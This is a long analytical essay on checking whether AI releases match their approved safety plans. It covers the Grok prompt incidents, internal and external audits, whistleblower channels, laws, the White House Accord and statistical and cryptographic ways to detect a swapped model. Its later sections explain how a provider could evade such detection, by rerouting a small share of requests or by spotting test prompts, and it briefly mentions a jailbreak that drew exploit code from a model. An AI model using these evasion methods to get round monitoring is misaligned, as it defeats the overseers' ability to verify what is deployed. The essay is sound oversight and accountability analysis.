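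After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could see each change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Outsiders could verify the publication of the prompts more easily than the other measures, though a published prompt doesn't prove that Grok is running on it.

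Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated old instructions through code that fed into the bot, and that the update was active for 16 hours. xAI also said it had noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, so the update must have run for several hours after that. That is slow for a company that had promised a round-the-clock team, though Grok's answers were public and xAI's staff may have needed time to find the cause.

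If xAI's account is accurate, the July failure did not break the May promise about unreviewed prompt changes, because old code added the instructions and nobody bypassed a review. A gate would have caught this only if it had compared the complete text that reached the model, including whatever other code added, with an approved version. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming one unnamed person in May and old code in July.

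### Whether a company can check itself

An outside auditor is unlikely to see as much as the company's own staff. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, its codebase and some of its staff's Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports. The model wrote that the section it reviewed was largely faithful, but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident entirely when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them in the report before publishing it.

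An outside reviewer would need weeks of negotiation to get the access that insiders already have. Insiders also know which settings matter, and they can switch off a bad configuration in less time than an outsider would need to ask about it.

The objection to internal checks is that the checker answers to the people who want the launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve releases, so a finding that a release broke the policy is partly a finding against them. A model Anthropic trained is hardly independent either, and the review includes a note from Mythos 5 about its own conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky has described "enormous" pressure to find Anthropic's models safe, which suggests the worry is realistic even when everyone acts in good faith.

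The objection is more serious for some clauses than for others. Comparing two fingerprints gives the same result whether the checker is eager to launch or critical of the release, provided the checker can't edit the record. Self-checking should therefore work well for the version, the configuration, the audience and the dates. It works much less well where someone has to judge whether a shortfall posed "minimal risk" or whether a safeguard is good enough.

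A company can reduce the conflict by having its checkers report to people with different duties. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that this rules out weighing stockholders' financial interests. But the duty applies only to directors, and at OpenAI the executives approve the launch. The duty would do more good if the person who compares the record with the release reported directly to the board's committee.

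The number of problems a company admits is a poor measure of how often it departs from its plans. Zvi was grateful that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming things, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had fewer failures, or they may not have looked for them. They will have less reason to look if readers punish the company that publishes.

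### Whistleblower channels

An employee who sees a release depart from its approved plan can bypass a checker with a conflict of interest by reporting it to someone else. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate each report promptly and protect the person who made it, and the board receives an update every quarter. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because an engineer who sees an odd setting is usually unsure whether it breaks the policy.

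California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the law. The channel covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who switches off a classifier or a contractor who notices that it is off.

Employees can report only the problems they can see. Anthropic used to promise its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. But as a result, an employee who knows how a system is configured may never read a passage that describes it incorrectly. During the eleven months when the contractor platforms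 ran without filters, flagged traffic never reached review, so the staff who would normally have seen a warning had nothing to report.

Internal channels can also fail because the people who receive reports don't act on them. An OpenAI director heard about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India in 2022, but the public learned of it only two years later. The last route is to go public, and Anthropic's policy says that it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns that way. Someone who goes public usually no longer has access to the logs, so the company can deny the story until another person with access checks it.

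## Checks by auditors, regulators and governments

Outside examiners can check a company's account only if they can see its records. They may get that access through a contract with the developer, a law, or an arrangement with a government. Most such schemes are less than two years old, and few are designed to check whether a particular release followed its plan.

### How a compliance review works

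In a compliance review, an independent party examines whether a developer followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run one, with methods borrowed largely from financial and security audits. A reviewer could apply the same methods to a single release plan.

The developer first chooses a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm and find that none has every skill needed. The Big Four accounting firms know how to review compliance and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of 2025 they had no experience with compliance reviews. The paper therefore suggests pairing an accounting firm with specialists.

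The reviewer then needs evidence, which the paper sorts into four tiers. Structural sources, such as board minutes and organization charts, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include approval emails and internal reports. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. Technical evidence comes from system logs, monitoring tools and tests of the live model. Access to more tiers makes the findings more reliable but increases the risk of a leak.

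What reviewers can find depends largely on the evidence they examine. They could have used the joint safety board's records to settle which GPT-4 features it had approved. But they could not have learned from minutes that classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, because there was apparently no decision to record. They would have needed the system logs or a test account on those platforms.

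Next, the reviewer turns broad commitments into things that someone can check. The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written, but then two reviewers may reach opposite verdicts on a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A control framework is more precise. The developer, or a firm it hires, states what must be true for a commitment to hold and lists the measures, called controls, that keep it true. Suppose a release plan requires a cyber classifier on every product that offers the model. The controls might be:

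- One named engineer keeps a list of every product and internal tool that can reach the model.
- The deployment system refuses to start the model without the classifier.
- An alarm sounds if the classifier logs nothing for ten minutes.
- Someone outside the launch team compares the list with network records every week.

The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and reports any deviations. The results are good evidence of a company's general discipline, but much weaker evidence about any one clause. If one of 50 controls has failed, a reviewer who tests ten at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If five have failed, the chance of finding at least one is 69%. For a release plan, it would be better to test the most important controls every time and sample only the rest.

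The company also has to decide what to publish, whether a bad result will delay anything, and when reviews take place. Homewood and colleagues offer three levels of ambition for each choice. The lowest and highest are:

| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What evidence? | Structural sources | All four tiers |
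| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By grading the framework as written | With a detailed control framework |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | A public summary, with details for selected parties such as governments |
| What if the company fails? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

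A minimalist review could be honest and still have almost no chance of finding execution drift. For example, the company could show accountants its organization chart in a quiet month, then announce that a review had taken place without giving the result. The paper describes this level as within reach for a company's first review, which is a reasonable argument for starting there. But people who read the announcement may give the company more credit than the review deserves.

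The comprehensive version has gaps too. The company defines the "key areas" itself and may act only on the findings it agrees with. Annual reviews are also better suited to checking a framework than a particular release. The paper considers reviews triggered by events such as planned launches, and notes that staff often behave better when they expect a review, which would be useful just before a launch. It still favors annual reviews, partly because event-based ones could burden companies with many models.

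By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Most of the outside reviews that companies have published since then serve a different purpose. In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, for example, METR assessed whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, which is closer to checking adequacy than compliance.

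Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of Homewood's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed a more demanding approach in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define four "AI Assurance Levels", from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditor. If auditors stated the level of each audit, readers could tell how much it could have found.

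### What the laws let an outsider check

California's SB 53 makes some departures from approved plans illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. They must not make materially false statements about their compliance.

An outsider can check whether these documents exist and when they appeared. It is much harder to check whether staff followed them, because the law gives the public no access to logs and requires no outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a developer leaves a required classifier off for eleven months, a court might count one violation or more than 300, one for each day. The outcome can also depend on how a single clause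 is read, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Vague frameworks also make enforcement harder. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks are probably more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office may matter more than the fines if it has enough expert staff, since an attorney general usually investigates only after someone complains.

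Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. These audits could give an outsider regular access to a developer's evidence, but auditors who see only policies and minutes will miss the same departures from the approved plan that a minimalist review misses.

California has paid more attention to who the auditors are. When introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed having state-designated organizations verify developers' safety, and AB 1405 proposed registering AI auditors and setting rules for their conduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California has since enacted laws creating a process for validating auditors. Validation may keep out incompetent auditors or those with conflicts of interest, but a qualified auditor still needs access to the developer's records.

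The European Union gives the strongest powers to its regulator for general-purpose models, the AI Office. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the office their frameworks. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they followed those frameworks, and record any failures. This assessment is close to a conformance report, although the company writes it about itself and sends it to the regulator rather than the public.

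Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it has enough skilled staff and asks for the right logs, it could use these powers to check compliance with most of the clauses that outsiders can't verify.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules seem to have led to a public fine for departing from a release plan. The lack of fines is weak evidence that developers comply, because the duties are new and the people best placed to notice a violation work for the developers.

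### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

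According to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor is supposed to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor would therefore be checking them against whatever the company intended. For example, OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitor to one of Astra's programming interfaces. If the company meant to leave that interface out, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended.

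Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. An auditor at one company may therefore approve a control that an auditor at another would reject. The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns.

Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditor may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review the company's compliance with the Accord. None of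 these milestones requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

Third-party evaluators working inside AI companies could check releases more closely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who was on site on launch day could compare the configuration with the approval record and ask the engineer on duty about any difference, so the company could correct a departure from the plan within hours.

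Evaluators need contracts that let them read production logs and publish findings the company dislikes, and that stop the company from removing them for doing so. Evaluators who spend months beside a launch team may also come to share its point of view. Partly for this reason, the US nuclear regulator limits how long each of its resident inspectors can stay at one power plant. AI companies could rotate their evaluators too, though a new evaluator would need time to learn the systems.

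### The June order and the suspension of Fable 5

The US government reviews some AI models before their release, under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

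The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which in a staged release may be weeks before the public launch. A developer could change the model or its safeguards in between, and the order does not require a second review. The order also rules out using this section of it to create a mandatory license. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that companies face no penalties under the order for not taking part, though those that don't may have more trouble winning government contracts.

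Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government placed both under export controls on 12 June, which required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. A release plan that limits access by nationality would have the same problem, because a developer can't follow an access rule it has no way to apply.

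The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older models and found that all of them, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government stopped the release over a fairly minor jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's prompts and access to the older models could repeat the test.

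Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it released a model or safeguards other than those it had approved. The government objected to the adequacy of the safeguards, and even perfect conformance to the approved plan would not have answered that objection.

Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of US organizations that the government approved on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also flagged more harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

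Because of the new classifier, the configuration users received on 1 July differed from the one Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier. An examiner would therefore need CAISI's later results as well as the pre-launch tests. Anthropic published its own summary of those results, but the number of attacks CAISI tried and how many worked are more useful.

When it announced the return, Anthropic also promised the government:

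- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic did not describe these promises as conditions of the return. If the government required them, a late notice about a jailbreak would depart from the approved terms. If Anthropic volunteered them, it could drop them as openly as it dropped the pause commitment from its own policy. Either way, "quick" sets no deadline, so an examiner would struggle to identify a breach.

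### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners and says OpenAI had told the government who they were. The company did not say how many there were. It judged Sol to be below its Critical cyber level and said it did not want this kind of government process to become the default.

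Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first. They add that, by OpenAI's account, the company supplied names and officials gave feedback. If officials had to approve each customer, giving Sol to anyone else would have departed from the plan, but if they only commented on the names, OpenAI could have overruled them without breaking any rule.

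Even with an agreed list, officials would have needed OpenAI's usage logs to confirm that only the customers on it had access. The public could check much less, since neither the customers' names nor the selection criteria were disclosed publicly. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also object that companies and customers cannot appeal if officials turn them away.

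OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The preview gave the company time for further testing by human attackers, and OpenAI said it would use customers' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocking. These are sensible uses of a staged release, but they meant the safeguards could change before the public launch, so a government that wanted to verify the final release would have had to check again in July.

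### Checking conformance to a plan the public cannot read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a permanent framework. They met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials discussed it with AI companies on 4 August. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models it covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

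Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term. It apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where access is logged in detail and limited for the developer's own employees.

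If these reports are accurate, the framework addresses one common cause of departures from approved plans, because officials would no longer test an early checkpoint that differs from the released one. They would also have a reference copy to compare with the release, but none of the reported terms requires anyone to make that comparison after launch.

Only the company and a few officials can read the framework, so only they can check whether a release followed it. Both have some reason to avoid finding a departure, which would embarrass the company and the officials who reviewed the model. The public may not know whether a model is covered, because the NSA's assessment is classified. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*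 that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them, and a list of working attacks would help criminals. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish the duties and deadlines.

The government could also let outsiders check more without releasing the approved plan for each model. On the day officials agree to a plan, they could publish a fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A court or congressional committee that later obtained the plan could use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. After the launch, the reviewers could publish a signed statement saying whether the release matched the plan. The public would still have to trust the reviewers,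 but someone with access could later prove their statement wrong.

These checks would require independent reviewers with enough staff. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people argue that this closeness could bring the center more attention and money, but it would also make it harder for the center to report that a release the White House had approved later departed from its plan.

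Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent third-party evaluation. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Such an agency would help outsiders most if it had to publish its findings about individual releases.

### How long a departure waits for an auditor

If an auditor visits once a year and always finds any departure from the approved plan, a departure that is equally likely to begin on any day goes undetected for six months on average. If the auditor has only a probability *p* of finding it at each visit, the average is 6 + 12(1 − *p*)/*p* months, because each miss adds a year. When *p* is 0.5, the average is 18 months.

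AI developers replace their best models much more often than once a year. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a new model takes the lead on a broad measure such as Epoch AI's capability index every seven weeks. With annual visits, the average wait for the next visit is six months, and the lead would change nearly four times in that period. An annual visit would have about a 13% chance of falling within a particular model's seven weeks at the top.

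A late audit can still be useful, because developers often keep older models in service and an auditor can study the logs of withdrawn ones. An annual auditor who never missed a problem would have taken six months on average to discover that classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, compared with the eleven months it actually took. But an auditor who arrives after a departure from the plan has ended can only help prevent later ones, and may not be able to reconstruct what happened if the company kept poor logs.

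Quarterly visits would cut the average wait to about six and a half weeks. A review before every launch could catch a wrong configuration before users receive it, but not a change made the following week. A 30-day review would also take up more than half of a seven-week cycle. But because companies develop several models at once, it might delay each launch without making launches less frequent. The company could instead compare versions and settings automatically every day, have an outsider check the most important clauses at each launch, and leave questions that take longer to answer to an annual review.

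### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Companies have to pay for a review, but the staff time it takes may be a bigger problem. Employees have to find documents and answer questions, often while they are preparing a launch. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and using an internal review to fix known problems first. They concede that reviews may still be too expensive for smaller developers. That objection is much weaker for the largest companies. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to test GPT-5.6's safeguards with automated attacks, so it could presumably afford to have someone confirm that it released the safeguards it had tested.

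A more serious concern is that a reviewer who can read system logs and security documents could leak them or let someone steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can't use that number to estimate the risk of a single review, since it covers all kinds of outside suppliers and not just auditors. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security, and they limit the danger by recording which files each reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Checking a release plan rarely requires access to the most valuable secrets. An auditor can compare two fingerprints without seeing the model's weights, and can confirm that a classifier was running without learning how the company trained it.

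Employees may also hold back information because they fear retaliation or worry that talking to an auditor will break a confidentiality agreement. Those who own shares may also have a financial reason to stay quiet, since a delayed launch could lose them money. Private interviews and clear legal advice help with the fears but do less about the financial incentive. The auditor should therefore rely as much as possible on records that the company's systems create automatically, and use interviews to find out which records to request.

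The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a large client it wants to keep, especially if that client provides much of its income. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also need to protect their reputations, and that a developer can choose one that sells it no other services. The need to protect a reputation is not always enough. Arthur Andersen was one of the most respected accounting firms in the world until its client Enron collapsed in 2001. Auditors with no other ties are also hard to find in AI, because the few organizations that understand frontier models well have often tested them for the companies they would audit.

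Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors. Having more than one reviewer makes it harder for a company to influence the result, and publishing the reviewer's own summary makes it harder to hide a bad result. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and bill the developer. The developer might pay about the same, but it could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

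## Checking that the model served is the model approved

An auditor can read the release plan and test the model without knowing which model is answering the public. The approver examined one set of weights with particular settings, while users reach only an app or an API. Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers could identify their family and developer but were unreliable about their size and numerical precision. A system prompt saying the model was Llama often changed even the name it gave.

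Most research on this problem concerns companies that run or resell other developers' models and could save money by swapping in a cheaper one. A developer serving its own model has less reason to cheat, but it can still deploy the wrong checkpoint by accident, and the same methods apply. Anyone can use the weakest methods, while the strongest require access to the developer's weights, logs or hardware.

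### Comparing answers from outside

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a single unexpected answer proves little. A two-sample test compares many answers from a trusted copy of the model with many from the public interface, and estimates whether both sets plausibly came from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ two answers from the interface, and k a score for how similar two answers are. Then:

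MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

E means the average over many answers. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, so the result is zero.

Suppose the approved model answers "heads" 70% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time, and that k is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.58 among the approved model's answers, 0.50 among the substitute's and 0.50 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.08. To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

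Gao and colleagues scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens matched. They asked five open models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia. With about ten answers per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking or quantization (storing the weights with less precision), so it typically caught such a change about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as another model's answers would. One author disclosed that he had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team published its code, so others can repeat the audit.

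Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test, which caught quantization less than 20% of the time on smaller models. They also warned that running the same model on different software can cause a false alarm. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider what changed, but it is poor evidence of dishonesty by itself.

Newer tests need less text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a color. Models have habitual favorites, which differ even between models from the same developer. The researchers ran five such prompts 50 times each on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, this gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the provider had either served the correct model or replaced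 it completely. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

In the same experiment, Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its system prompt, output limit or other settings. Some minor changes often made the model fail the test, and the larger changes made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. This sensitivity is a problem for someone who only wants to identify the weights. It may help an approver, because the system prompt is also part of the served configuration, but the test doesn't reveal which part changed.

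All these tests need a trusted set of answers for comparison. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can run the model and produce such a set. Outsiders can reach a closed model such as Astra only through the developer's interface, which is what they want to check. An approver could solve this by sending the prompts during pre-release testing and keeping the answers. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 reference answers per model, for less than $1 for each model they priced.

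### Watching for changes over time

An outsider without a trusted copy of the model can still compare an API's current behavior with its past behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using the token probabilities that some APIs return with the text. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted.

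In trials on models deliberately altered by small amounts, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 50% for guessing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers they contacted either did not reply or declined to give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible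 there.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text. It uses prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger, newer one.

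These methods can show that something changed after the approval date, but not what changed or whether the approver had agreed to it. If the developer served the wrong model from the first day, these methods would not detect it, because there would be no change to find.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can make a substitution much harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. If it sends a share *q* of requests to a substitute model, the answers come from the mixture (1 − *q*)P + *q*R, where P is the approved model's distribution of answers and R is the substitute's. The mixture's difference from P is proportional to *q*, so MMD², a squared distance, is proportional to *q*².

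In the earlier example, if 10% of requests go to the substitute, users see "heads" 68% of the time instead of 70%, and MMD² is 0.0008, compared with 0.08 for a full substitution. When two sets are this similar, the random error in the estimate falls roughly in proportion to the number of answers collected. To detect a substitute that receives a share *q* of requests, the tester therefore needs about 1/*q*² times as many answers as for a full substitution, which is 100 times as many for a 10% share and 10,000 times as many for 1%.

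Cai and colleagues saw this effect in practice. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized version of a large Llama model, the MMD test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is also its false positive rate.

A tester who can guess which model was substituted does better. Miao and colleagues simulated providers that rerouted a fixed share of requests at random, and estimated that share by comparing the answers with stored answers from 16 models. With 2,500 requests, the typical error was below two percentage points, so a 10% share would be clearly detectable but a 1% share would not. The simulations also assumed that the stored answers described each model perfectly, which real stored answers don't.

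Cost is a minor obstacle, since half a million requests would cost less than $100 at the prices Miao and colleagues paid. The bigger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect a 1% substitution will also flag harmless differences in software or settings. The 1/*q*² rule has one exception. If the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the approved model never gives, one such answer is enough to reveal the substitution, and the number of requests needed grows only in proportion to 1/*q*.

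A provider can also cheat by looking for test prompts and sending those to the approved model. Five fixed questions about letters and colors would be easy to recognize. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the MMD test on unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. It cautions that passing the test does not certify that a reseller serves the model it claims to, because the test covers only the answers the tester collected.

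### Fingerprints and build records

A cooperative developer can offer much better evidence, starting with a hash of the weights, the short fingerprint that a deployment gate compares. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256, so a match between a file's hash and the tested checkpoint's hash shows that the two are identical. Hashing a one-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes.

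A hash identifies a file, but the server may have loaded a different one. The auditor has to trust whoever computed the hash, or the software that computed it when the server started.

Harmless processing can make a strict hash comparison fail even if the developer followed the plan exactly. Before launch, engineers may quantize the weights or split them across many chips, and either step produces files with new hashes. A signed build record can link these files to the approved checkpoint. It lists the checkpoint's hash, the exact program that converted it and the hash of the result, and the build system signs the list with a secret key. An auditor with access can repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file.

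The signature proves that someone with the key made the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the record is true, so the auditor also has to trust the build system and the people who control the key. It also doesn't show that quantization left the model's behavior unchanged. If the approver tested only the original weights, the plan should either allow this particular conversion or require new tests afterward.

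A record like this should cover the whole served configuration, not just the weights. Comparing model hashes would not have detected the classifiers missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, because their absence would not have changed the hash of any model.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can provide evidence about what a server has loaded. They contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software in this area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The software can then hash the weights as it loads them. A user or auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

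If everything works, this attestation proves that a genuine chip is running the approved program with the approved weights. Cai and colleagues considered it the most robust defense against a provider that swaps models in software. They measured how much it slowed Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell by about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With only one request at a time, output fell by about 15%. Frontier models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so their slowdown could be quite different.

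Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. The provider usually still has physical control of the machine, and anyone who managed to extract the signing key could forge attestations. The auditor also has to know what the approved program does. If the software is secret, a matching hash proves only that it hasn't changed, so Cai and colleagues argue that the software needs to be open source. A developer unwilling to publish its code could let an auditor inspect it privately and then publish the hash.

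A company could also run one attested server for auditors and send most users elsewhere. To prevent this, the user's software can encrypt each request so that it can be decrypted only with a key that exists inside the attested environment. Ordinary chat apps would need to build this in, because an attestation that only auditors check is much weaker evidence of which model users receive.

### Cryptographic proofs

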